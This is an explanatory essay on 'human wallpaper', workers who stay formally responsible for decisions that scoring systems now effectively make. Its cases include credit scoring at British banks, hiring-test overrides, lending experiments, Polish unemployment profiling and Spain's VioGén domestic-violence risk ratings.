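# Human wallpaper: workers who keep their jobs after automation takes over their decisions

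## What it means to keep a job and lose control of its decisions

Some workers keep their title, pay and duty to sign after a computer system takes over the decisions they were hired to make. For example, a credit officer at a bank receives an application for a small-business loan with a risk score above the bank's cut-off. She opens the file, finds no information that the scoring system lacked, and clicks "approve". The bank's records name her as the person who granted the loan, and if the borrower defaults, her manager will ask her about it. But the score had determined the outcome before she opened the file. The same people would have got the same loans if a colleague with no lending experience had clicked the button instead.

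Her job has become a nominal role, one whose holder is formally responsible for decisions but has little or no effect on them. "Human wallpaper" is a figurative name for people in that position, not an established term. The legal paper *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) uses a similar image, calling a vehicle-registration clerk an "ornamental" part of the system's interface when the clerk delivers a refusal but has no power to alter it.

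Unlike the credit officer, who has the right to refuse the loan, the clerk has no right to waive the rule. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with workers to describe a newer form of the clerk's position, in which an AI system held the authority for a decision and staff had to explain it to customers. Those workers are messengers, because a nominal role in the strict sense also requires formal responsibility, with a signature that makes the decision count as the worker's own.

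What counts as "little" effect is a matter of degree, and the same officer may have a nominal role in small loans and a real one in large loans. The definition also does not imply that the decisions have got worse. Decisions based on a score may well be more accurate or more consistent than the officer's were. Evidence about whether she controls the decisions does not settle whether they are good, or vice versa.

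### What a nominal role is not

When an employer automates a credit officer's decisions but keeps the officer in a nominal role, the payroll looks the same as before, so a count of jobs will not detect the change. Not every job that survives automation becomes nominal, however. The Social Europe commentary *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* uses IKEA as its main example. IKEA introduced a customer-service bot in 2021, kept the 8,500 people in its call centres, and retrained them over two years to take the hard cases and sell interior design by video. Someone who resolves cases that the bot could not still makes decisions. The commentary also describes Norwegian newspapers where an editor now reads every AI-written summary before it is published, a practice that followed a false report in 2023 that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Whether that editor's role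 is nominal depends partly on whether she also reads the article and whether she can hold the summary back.

Augmentation is the use of technology that makes a worker better at a task while the worker still decides. The same software may augment a worker's judgement or replace it. If the credit officer reads the score, phones the applicant, learns of a new contract that the data did not show, and lends despite a poor score, the score has informed her judgement. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) also holds that whether AI augments or replaces human judgement depends on who has the decision rights. Its test is whether the worker who does the task can act on her own AI-assisted judgement or whether the output goes to a supervisor who has the authority to decide.

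Hidden human labour is the reverse of a nominal role, but the two are easy to confuse because both give a false impression of who does the work. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues sort systems by whether a human appears to take part in the decision and whether one really does. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person only appears to decide, after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. "Faux automation" is their term for systems that appear automatic but rely on people working out of sight. Their examples include Expensify, an expense-report app that paid online workers to transcribe receipts, and the Kiwibot, a delivery robot on the Berkeley campus for which workers in Colombia sent directions every five to ten seconds. The Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025) presents a broader argument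 by David Nemer and André Sobal that supposedly autonomous systems function only because of crowdworkers and content moderators. The credit officer is in the opposite position to these workers, whose judgements count but go unrecognised.

### Formal and real authority

A distinction from economics makes this precise. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They point out that in ordinary firms, people with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

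Their model explains why. A superior and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. Both can put effort into studying them, and the superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best and doesn't need his advice. If she is uninformed and he proposes a project, she accepts it. That is her best move given what she knows, because some of the projects are disasters and a blind choice might land on one, whereas his proposal is worth something to her on average as long as their interests overlap. In those cases he controls the decision even though she has the right to make it, and nobody has broken a rule or shirked.

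The superior's expected payoff in the model is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her own effort. A small increase in E therefore brings her (1 − αe)·B per unit, and she stops investigating where the extra cost equals that gain. If αe is 0.5, the gain is half of B. If the subordinate becomes so good and so well aligned with her that αe is 0.95, the gain is a twentieth of B, one tenth of what it was. The more reliable the subordinate, the less it pays to check him, and the more of the real authority passes to him.

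Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is a person, so applying their 1997 model to a scoring system extends the theory. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes that extension explicitly, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The model's account of the superior carries over well, since a reviewer weighs the effort of a closer look against the likely gain whether a person or a system made the recommendation. Its account of the subordinate doesn't carry over, because it assumes that a subordinate who expects fewer reversals will put more effort into finding good projects. A superior who looks less often therefore gets more effort from a human subordinate, but a loan officer who stops reading the files gets no extra effort from a credit scoring system.

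Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 recommendations a month, investigates 5% of them and accepts the rest as they come. She has formal authority over all 1,000, but real authority over at most the 50 she investigates. The number may be lower because E in the model is the chance of becoming informed, and looking into a case does not guarantee that. If in 20 of the 50 she finds only the data that the system had already used, she knows enough to choose in the other 30, or 3% of the total. If she then agrees with the system in 28 and changes two, her override rate (the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes) is 0.2%. But she had real authority over all 30, because she would have changed any of them had she found a reason to. Counting overrides is therefore not enough to measure control.

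The reviewer's 50 investigations can affect the other 950 only if her findings reach the people who maintain the scoring system and they change it. Tax audits can also work by deterrence, which has no effect on a scoring system. A tax office that audits one return in twenty influences the other nineteen, since no taxpayer knows who is next. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this situation from theirs because in the tax case both sides know beforehand what counts as cheating, and more checking makes people behave better.

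The right to refuse has some value even to a reviewer who knows nothing about the case. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this in a variant of their model where some projects would harm the superior. The superior can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses enough to rule those projects out. Similarly, a credit officer who may refuse to sign until the file contains proof of income has kept some real authority, even though she has not formed her own view of the loan.

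Several of the conditions that shift control downward in the model are common in office work, including overload and urgency. A superior with too many matters under her has little time to learn about each, and ends up endorsing proposals she would otherwise have rejected. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait until the annual report is presented to them usually have to approve it, because by then there is no time to do anything else. An employer can thus move real authority from a reviewer to a system without changing her job description, just by sending her more cases.

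### Quasi-automation, the human in the loop, and automation bias

The political scientist Ben Wagner calls the extreme case quasi-automation. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) defines it as the inclusion of people as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated decision process. In one of his cases, border searches, an algorithm uses airline passenger records to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals, and police officers then choose whom to stop. In theory they may ignore a lead, but Wagner thinks they almost never do, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm and so want results from every lead. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know the practice, not from a count of ignored leads. He also cites a figure from the European border agency Frontex that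 a guard has 12 seconds on average to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. Some officers, he reports, could adjust the algorithm based on what the searches found. Such feedback can let a reviewer's work influence cases she never sees, but it comes after the event and gives the officer at the gate no say over the traveller in front of her. Quasi-automation also matters in law, because rules written for fully automated decisions may not apply once a person has approved the result.

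The person who stamps a system's decisions is usually called a "human in the loop", a phrase with several incompatible meanings. In the broadest sense, it means that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an arrangement in which a machine first sorts cases and a human has some meaningful influence over what happens to particular ones. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) uses the phrase for systems in which the AI drives the process and people step in selectively. It contrasts these with "AI in the loop", where the person remains the main decision-maker and the software assists. The broadest sense is the useful one for studying nominal roles, because a definition that requires meaningful influence excludes rubber-stamping reviewers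 and so settles in advance whether the arrangement works.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the superior rubber-stamps a proposal because she has no other evidence. She needs more information or time, whereas a biased reviewer already has the contrary evidence and gives it too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls automatic endorsement the dominant failure of teams that combine people and AI. It cautions that the largest synthesis of experiments it relies on pools very mixed results, mostly from before the current generation of models and often involving simple classifiers, so the size of the problem with newer systems is less certain than its existence.

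Incentives can be a third source of inattention. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an employer who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices may be closer to what the employer wants, but a person who does not get to decide has less reason to learn about the options. An employer who needs that effort is therefore more likely to leave the decision with the person, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), describing the research, used the image of people falling asleep at the wheel. For nominal roles, the result implies that a reviewer's carelessness can be a consequence of her lost control as well as a cause of it. If her verdict rarely matters, she stops preparing for it and has less to contribute when it does matter.

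### Control lost before the review begins

In the cases so far, the system makes one recommendation and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. But much of the control over a decision is exercised earlier, in selecting what the reviewer sees. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, makes this its main point. A recruiter studies a shortlist, a credit officer a risk score, a procurement director a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but by then the system has ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default. Bader offers no measurements, though the mechanism needs little proof beyond arithmetic. If software cuts 200 job applications to ten, the recruiter can choose freely among those ten but has no say over the exclusion of the other 190, however carefully she reads the files she receives.

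In 2019, Wagner described how Facebook's system chose which posts reached a human moderator. The choice depended on the number and subject of user complaints, how urgent Facebook considered them, whether the press had picked up the story, and whether a complaint came from a source such as a judge or the police. According to anecdotal reports, an ordinary post needed dozens of complaints before a person looked at it. The moderator then had a few seconds to decide what to do with it, and she had no say over posts that fell below the threshold.

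Selection of evidence is harder to notice than selection of cases. If a summary leaves out the new contract, the credit officer has no sign that anything is missing, and the recommendation looks well supported to her. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, makes the broader point that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives come up can shape a decision without any right to approve it. It is doubtful that more output from the same system would help. The paper notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

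Defaults influence decisions because departing from them takes time and effort. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces with the same software. In one, staff can question the recommended assignments and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations are the assignments unless an employee justifies an exception. The authority of the software's output therefore comes entirely from the organisation's rules. Aghion and Tirole's paper contains a simple model that can be applied to the second workplace. In it, a superior can stop a project after it has started, but only at a cost c, and so intervenes only when the loss from letting it run is greater than c. For an employee facing a default, c consists of filling in a form, talking to a manager and waiting. Any error that would cause a loss smaller than c goes through, even if she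 has noticed it.

### Four questions to ask of a job

A worker's control over a decision depends partly on whether she has information beyond the system's output, as a credit officer does when she telephones the applicant instead of relying on the score alone. The source of the information matters more than the amount, because a thick file that the system compiled may contain nothing that could reveal the system's mistake. Wagner's seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation include access to all relevant information and the person's qualifications. These two belong together because a reviewer cannot use evidence she is unable to interpret.

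Workers' control over a decision depends partly on how much time they have to make it. Twelve seconds at a border, or a few seconds for a disturbing image, allow little more than a reflex. The actual time per case is the figure to check, because a procedure manual may require a full review that the daily quota makes impossible. Wagner also asks what support people get to sustain the work, because such tasks demand long concentration.

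The next question is whether workers can say no without penalty. Penalties include discipline and lost bonuses, but also the small recurring burdens that make up c. Bader warns in a World Economic Forum piece that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers have to defend every departure from a recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, request further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. Workers can also be penalised for saying yes. Wagner treats heavy personal liability combined with little control as a sign that the organisation keeps the person to absorb blame, which is close to what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

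The last question is whether the workers' judgement changes outcomes. When a reviewer very rarely disagrees with the machine, she may have too little agency, or the system may be accurate enough to give even a careful reviewer few reasons to object. Wagner considers the first explanation likely, because a reviewer with real agency should disagree regularly. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve the same kind of action, the organisation may be able to automate it safely. A long run of approvals could therefore reflect informed agreement, inattention or a review that nobody needs. Telling these apart requires some idea of what would have happened with a different reviewer or none, and for most jobs the employer has never tried to find out.

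## Bank lending staff after credit scoring

Lending is one of the few kinds of work where researchers have been able to make that comparison, because lenders record both the recommendation and the loan, and borrowers either repay or default. Credit scoring reached Britain's high-street banks in the 1980s, and branch managers from that time have described how it changed their work.

### What the branch manager decided

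Leyshon and Thrift (1999), in *Lists come alive*, treat credit scoring as a change in the kind of knowledge banks relied on. In a traditional retail bank, the local manager and staff were the ones who knew the market. Large consumer databases then took over much of that role. In a passage that Poon (2017) quotes, Leyshon and Thrift call this "a new form of governmentality", a term from Michel Foucault for governing people through knowledge about them. A head office with a good enough database could set lending policy for customers nobody there had met.

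Vik (2017), in *The computer says no*, interviewed 32 retired bank staff to find out what the local knowledge had consisted of. Of these, 25 were former branch managers, and the interviewees came mostly from Midland (later HSBC) and Barclays. Most had answered notices in the banks' retirement magazines, so they were a self-selected group with some reason to think well of their old skills. Vik does not treat them as representative.

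Bank managers, nearly all of them men, mainly lent to local businesses. Each could lend up to a personal limit without asking anyone. One Midland/HSBC manager recalled a limit of £100,000 in the early 2000s, when the manager of a rival bank nearby could lend only £30,000, and only if the loan passed credit scoring. Studying for the bankers' exams had taught managers to value assets and read cash-flow projections. They also assessed loans using what they learned about local firms at the rotary club and the chamber of trade.

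A manager who lent badly could lose this authority. In its daily circular of appointments, Midland described such a manager as having moved to "duties where his signature is no longer required." Under that custom, a manager stopped signing when the bank stopped trusting his judgement, whereas a worker in a nominal role goes on signing.

### What the score and its cut-off decided

A scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant, such as income and past repayments, and adds them up into an estimate of how likely the person is to repay. Head office then sets a cut-off. If the cut-off is 600 and an applicant scores 590, the manager's opinion of her matters only if he may override the result. The decision has otherwise passed to whoever chose the facts, weighted them and placed the cut-off. (In its SCHUFA ruling of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as the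 decision if the lender draws strongly on it.)

The American firm Fair, Isaac and Company pioneered scoring in the late 1950s. British mail-order firms adopted it in the 1970s and banks in the 1980s, first for personal loans and then for small businesses. Vik's interviewees said the score was advisory at first, but managers found it steadily harder to override. Vik cites a 1992 account of the Bank of Scotland that describes the same sequence.

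A manager may override the score by lending to someone who failed or refusing someone who passed. From about 1982, a Barclays manager whom Vik calls Barry turned down some personal loans that had passed. The branch knew the customer's history, which the scorecard lacked, and thought the debt would be too heavy for him. Barry's superiors told him off and said that the history was not relevant.

One interviewee used the word "deskilled", which covers several different positions. Managers who could freely override an advisory score still had real authority, but if they risked a reprimand for doing so, their role was becoming nominal. Others lost even the formal right to decide. A former Midland manager described how, between 1980 and 1983, the bank moved lending from branches to area offices and left branch managers with only very small personal loans and the running of the premises. When a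 business customer asked for credit, these managers were messengers who could only pass on a decision made elsewhere.

These managers did not always carry the blame for decisions they no longer made. One recalled that if a scored loan went into default, the branch was protected because the loan had passed at the time. When a Bank of Scotland subsidiary promoted credit scoring to its employees, it presented this transfer of responsibility as a major selling point. Automation therefore does not inevitably create a moral crumple zone, because an employer can take away blame along with control, although the manager may still regret losing control.

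Selling replaced much of the lending work that branch staff had lost. Banks set a few loose sales targets in the 1980s, then added many more in the 1990s and tied them to pay. One manager remembered his area director phoning almost every day to ask what he was selling. Processing centres took over account administration, so branches could no longer fix customers' problems themselves.

Many managers lost their jobs altogether. TSB grouped its branches in clusters of eight to ten, each under one senior manager, and cut 2,000 managers before it merged with Lloyds in 1995. In The Independent's *Do you know your bank manager*, the banking analyst Ian Gordon, who worked for a large bank in the 1990s, recalls "a purge of one-third" of its branch managers.

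It is hard to say how much of this was due to credit scoring. Deregulation had sharpened competition, banks were cutting costs, and the sales targets would have restricted managers even without a scorecard. Scoring did make centralisation easier, because a branch no longer needed anyone who could appraise a loan. The pace of change also varied. A study of Scottish branch managers in the early 1990s found that they still had a great deal of autonomy in business lending. Between 1993 and 1996, *IT-enabled credit risk modernization* followed a major British bank as it introduced a decision-support system for loans to mid-sized companies.

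### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Vik's interviewees disagreed about whether their own judgement had been more reliable than the score in business lending, and interviews cannot settle that. Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from recruitment. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced the same job test for low-skilled service work. The exact job is confidential, but the paper compares it to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Recruiting managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone.

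The firms cared about how long people stayed because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Locations adopted the test at different dates, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The rating therefore contained useful information, and the next question was whether managers added any when they overruled it.

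Their model of the manager assumes that hiring applicant i gives her a payoff of

U = (1 − k)·a + k·b,

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm and b is anything else that draws the manager to him, such as a shared hobby or a false belief that she can read people. The weight k runs from 0 for a manager who wants exactly what the firm wants to 1 for one who ignores it. She also has a private, imprecise signal of a from the interview. A manager will overrule the test more often if her signal is good, but also if k is high. In the first case her hires should be better than those of a colleague who follows the test, and in the second they should be worse. The firm cannot see k or the signal, but it can see how long the hires stay.

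Hoffman and colleagues measured overruling in a way that allowed for different pools of applicants. For each yellow hire, they counted the green applicants who weren't hired, and for each red hire, they counted the unhired greens and yellows. They divided the total by the highest count possible for that pool and number of vacancies to get an exception rate. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. The highest possible count is 16, because if she had hired both reds, each would have gone ahead of eight better-rated applicants. Her exception rate is 4/16, or 25%, close to the actual average of 22%.

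Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, overruling the test at a rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. Between managers at the 10th and 90th percentiles, the difference was about 15%. Adopting the test also helped less at locations where managers often overruled it.

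Hoffman and colleagues considered whether these managers had faced unusually weak green applicants. Some green and yellow applicants whom a manager had passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month, so the researchers compared them with the people she had preferred. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, and the estimate was imprecise. Output data on some 62,000 workers at six of the firms showed no sign that managers had traded shorter stays for faster work.

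The data do not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green had declined counts as an exception, even though the manager followed the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only applicant pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this is less likely. The study makes a good case that managers who often overrode the test did worse, but it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake or that banning exceptions would help. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limits on discretion could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of the good ones. Still, a firm that read the findings might reasonably let the test decide and keep its recruiters in a nominal role, and its hires might well stay longer.

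### Lenders who could adjust a score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, used a randomised experiment and reached a more favourable view of human discretion. Their 428 lenders were suppliers that give trade credit, delivering goods and letting the customer pay later. All used a platform called Credit2B, where a neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The suppliers had more than 7,000 customers on average and could hardly assess each one by hand.

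On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider next to the recommended limit and were invited to move it if they had private information about the customer. The others saw no change. Both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, but many firms required the Credit2B report as part of a loan's paperwork. The slider made departing from the recommendation easier because it changed the figure in the report itself. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with fully automated ones.

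Among lenders with the slider, the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the control group. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and did not lend more in total. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more than those of the control group's customers.

This improvement came only from private companies with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk for public companies or for private ones with a social media account. Costello and colleagues infer that the model could now use sources beyond financial statements, which left less for the lender to add.

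The results were different again for customers that several suppliers were competing for, where the lenders with the slider ended up with worse credit risk than the control group but a larger increase in sales orders. Their judgement was poor when measured by late payment, which is what the model predicted, but it may have been a sound way to win business. An override can look like an error because the person has a goal that the model wasn't built for.

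The experiment covers only three months after the slider's release, too short for many losses to appear. The platform did not record how lenders moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the loans. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

### Information and incentives

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who often overruled a test with managers who seldom did, while Costello and colleagues compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. Discretion could help a group on average even if the people who used it most did badly.

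The recruiters and suppliers in the two studies also had different information. Recruiters had an interview and a résumé as well as the test, but they generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A supplier may visit a customer's premises and see its orders change from month to month. Incentives probably differed too, since a supplier that misjudges a customer goes unpaid, but neither study had good data on what the individual decision-makers stood to gain.

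*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, then let an AI model make all the decisions. It brought people back in mid-2023 because, under a legal cap on interest rates, it could no longer charge enough for risky loans, and so the model was rejecting too many applicants. Now the model recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. These officers are far from human wallpaper, since the model had recommended denying 61% of the loans they approved in 2024.

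On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the model's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but some large losses pulled their average down. This average deserves little weight. When the model recommended denying a loan, Chen and colleagues credit it with the estimated profit from lending at the amount and rate it had suggested, even though a denial would have earned nothing. The data also omit the applicants the officers turned down.

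An officer's contribution to profit varied from loan to loan. It was about 0.9 percentage points higher than on other loans when her notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help with the debt. It was about one point lower when she and the borrower came from the same hometown, and 0.7 points lower when she was behind her colleagues in the number of loans approved, which the company displayed on a large screen. Loans approved in the last working hour on Fridays also did worse. The largest drop, 1.4 points, was for borrowers who also had loans from other institutions, which made the case more complicated.

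In July 2024 the company began giving equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate on their earlier loans when it evaluated them. After that, several kinds of outside information added more to profit, and hometown ties no longer had a clear effect. Tiredness and complicated cases did more damage, perhaps because officers were attempting harder judgements. This is a before-and-after comparison, so another change that summer could explain the results, but it suggests that how much the same officers add to the same model can depend on what their employer rewards.

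*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a car lender in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, which is a reason to doubt the common view that software should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. The customers for whom Costello's lenders did better were also hard to judge, but because data about them were missing. The algorithm has the advantage when a case is hard because there is a lot of data to combine, but a person may do better when the file is nearly empty, provided that she can find out what is missing.

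In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an ASU News interview, Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses his field experiment with loan officers. They made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

### The case for central scoring and the case against it

A scorecard gives two applicants with the same data the same answer at any branch, while a manager with discretion may treat them differently. Vik, following the sociologist Max Weber, points out that this discretion lets a manager show compassion but also favour his friends. The hometown ties at the Chinese lender show that favouritism is still a problem. Scoring does not remove it entirely, because someone still has to enter the data. In slides about their experiment, Jansen and colleagues cite research in which loan officers had incentives to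 manipulate the figures to get applications approved. They also cite studies in which automated lending reduced discrimination.

The other main argument for credit scoring is cost. Only about two fifths of British adults had a current account in the early 1970s, compared with more than 90% when Vik was writing, so long interviews with every borrower would have been very expensive. Banks also blamed the loan interview for many of their bad debts in the 1980s and 1990s. Even most of the retired managers accepted scoring for personal loans, and some thought it predicted repayment better than they had.

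Most of the lending staff objected to using credit scoring for business loans, where they thought the knowledge they had built up over years mattered more. Evidence from trade credit supports this view for firms with little data on record, but much less so for other firms. Some staff also felt they owed customers a duty of care, which included refusing loans that customers could not afford. Even an accurate score does not cover that duty if it predicts only whether the bank will be repaid. Central scoring also makes errors uniform, so a badly chosen scorecard weight that penalises builders harms them at every branch, rather than in one town as a prejudiced manager would.

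Discretion is difficult to restore once a bank has removed it. Branch managers had learned to lend by working their way up from the most junior jobs. Senior clerks and assistant managers took over many of their branches, but they had little chance to learn business lending there because those decisions were now made elsewhere. The Chinese company decided it needed loan officers again after less than three years without them, and it filled the jobs with new hires.

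## Public officials who may overrule a risk score

A lender that wrongly overrules a score loses money. A public official's mistake mostly harms someone else, who usually can't turn to another office the way a rejected borrower can try another bank. Governments that use scores therefore tend to promise that an official will make the final decision. Poland made this promise about help for the unemployed, Spain about police protection for victims of domestic violence, the United Kingdom about immigration enforcement, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania about reports of child abuse and neglect. Officials in all four places had the formal right to depart from the system's output, but that right made much more difference in some places than in others.

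### Job counsellors in Poland

Poland's labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. The software put every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help a job centre could offer, such as vocational training or an apprenticeship. People in profile III had access to the least help. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to end up in profile III.

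The software already had some facts about each person, including any disability and where they lived. It took another 15 from an interview that a counsellor conducted at a computer. The questions sounded open-ended, but the counsellor had to match each reply to an answer on a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 answers. Suppose a man explains that he looks after his father and that the last bus to his village leaves before the evening shift ends. The counsellor can enter only one of these as the main obstacle. The software then adds up the points and shows her a profile.

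The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers from the people they interviewed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry justified this as protection against abuse by the unemployed. Hiding the answers also gave the man with no evening bus little chance of noticing that the counsellor had picked the wrong one. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, recommended giving people a right to appeal against their profile. Without that right, they depended heavily on the counsellor being willing to change it.

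Counsellors reportedly changed only 0.58% of profiles. At that rate, a counsellor who interviewed ten people a day would have changed one every three or four weeks. The Panoptykon Foundation studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It reportedly attributed the low figure to lack of time, fear of how superiors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. A counsellor who would change a profile if she had ten more minutes or a more tolerant boss has lost real authority, but one who leaves the result alone because she thinks it is right may still have it, if she has some grounds for thinking so.

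Most counsellors were probably not content with the results. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. But these are the views of offices rather than individual counsellors, and an office could find profiling useless even if the results were right. If most people plainly belong in profile II, a counsellor learns nothing when the software puts them there, and has no reason to move them.

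The override rate may also understate the counsellors' influence, because they chose the answers that produced the score. A counsellor who wanted the man with no evening bus to get training could have entered a different obstacle, and the records would then show that she had accepted the profile. Such workarounds give a worker some control, but she has to guess how the software weighs each answer, and her disagreement stays hidden from anyone who might correct the scoring.

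The system ended for a different reason. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the ground that parliament, rather than the government, should have set out in law what data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year. The court did not decide whether counsellors had any real say in the results. Niklas, a legal scholar who wrote about the system, concluded more broadly that a government should consider how much discretion a task needs before automating it to make it more efficient.

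### Police officers in Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. For most of that time the ratings ran from negligible to extreme. Each level has its own protective measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest ratings, while women with the highest get protections that include an alarm button.

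In 2022 Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes how an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, including whether her husband had used a weapon or shown controlling behaviour. VioGén rated the risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband later killed her.

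An officer who thinks a rating is too low can raise it by hand. The change may take seconds, but a higher rating commits the force to more work, so an officer in a busy station has a reason not to raise it. He also has some protection from blame if he keeps a low rating and the woman is attacked, since he can say he followed the system. Managers at British banks had similar protection when a loan that had passed credit scoring defaulted.

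Officers reportedly keep the automatic rating about 95% of the time. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article, attributes this figure to officials, while AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. Several publications may have repeated a single measurement, which would predate large changes to the system. The figure is therefore better evidence of how officers behaved a decade ago than of how they behave now.

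The same 95% appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had offered the Interior Ministry a free and confidential internal audit several times since 2018. The ministry welcomed the offer but did not act on it. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Of the women they interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén. Women reached through a support group may have had worse experiences than average, so this percentage may not hold for everyone VioGén has assessed. Eticas also found that only 35% of women knew their risk score, which means the rest could not tell the officer if it looked wrong.

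The ministry's case has come largely from Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages. He told Australia's ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust it. He also said that it greatly reduces bias in professionals' subjective judgements, and that the aim is to use the tool and the professional together.

Experience may lead officers to trust VioGén because they have seen its ratings turn out to be right. It may also make them less alert. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research on systems that give people direct answers. People relied on these systems more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Officers also get poor feedback on VioGén's ratings. If a woman with a high rating comes to no harm, the rating may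 have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Officers also never learn that a rating was too low if the woman suffers more violence but does not report it.

Critics of VioGén often point to the women who have died. Government figures in The Star show that since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings and found that the system had rated the woman's risk as negligible or low in 55 of them. Most women receive one of these two ratings, so more than half of the killings would be expected in this group even if the ratings carried no information. Suppose that one woman in seven is rated medium or above. The other 43 killings would then come from that seventh, and a woman in it would have been nearly five times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating, despite the extra protection.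 Ministry figures on repeat violence also suggest that the ratings contain some information. About 8% of women rated negligible reported further harm, compared with 14% of those rated low.

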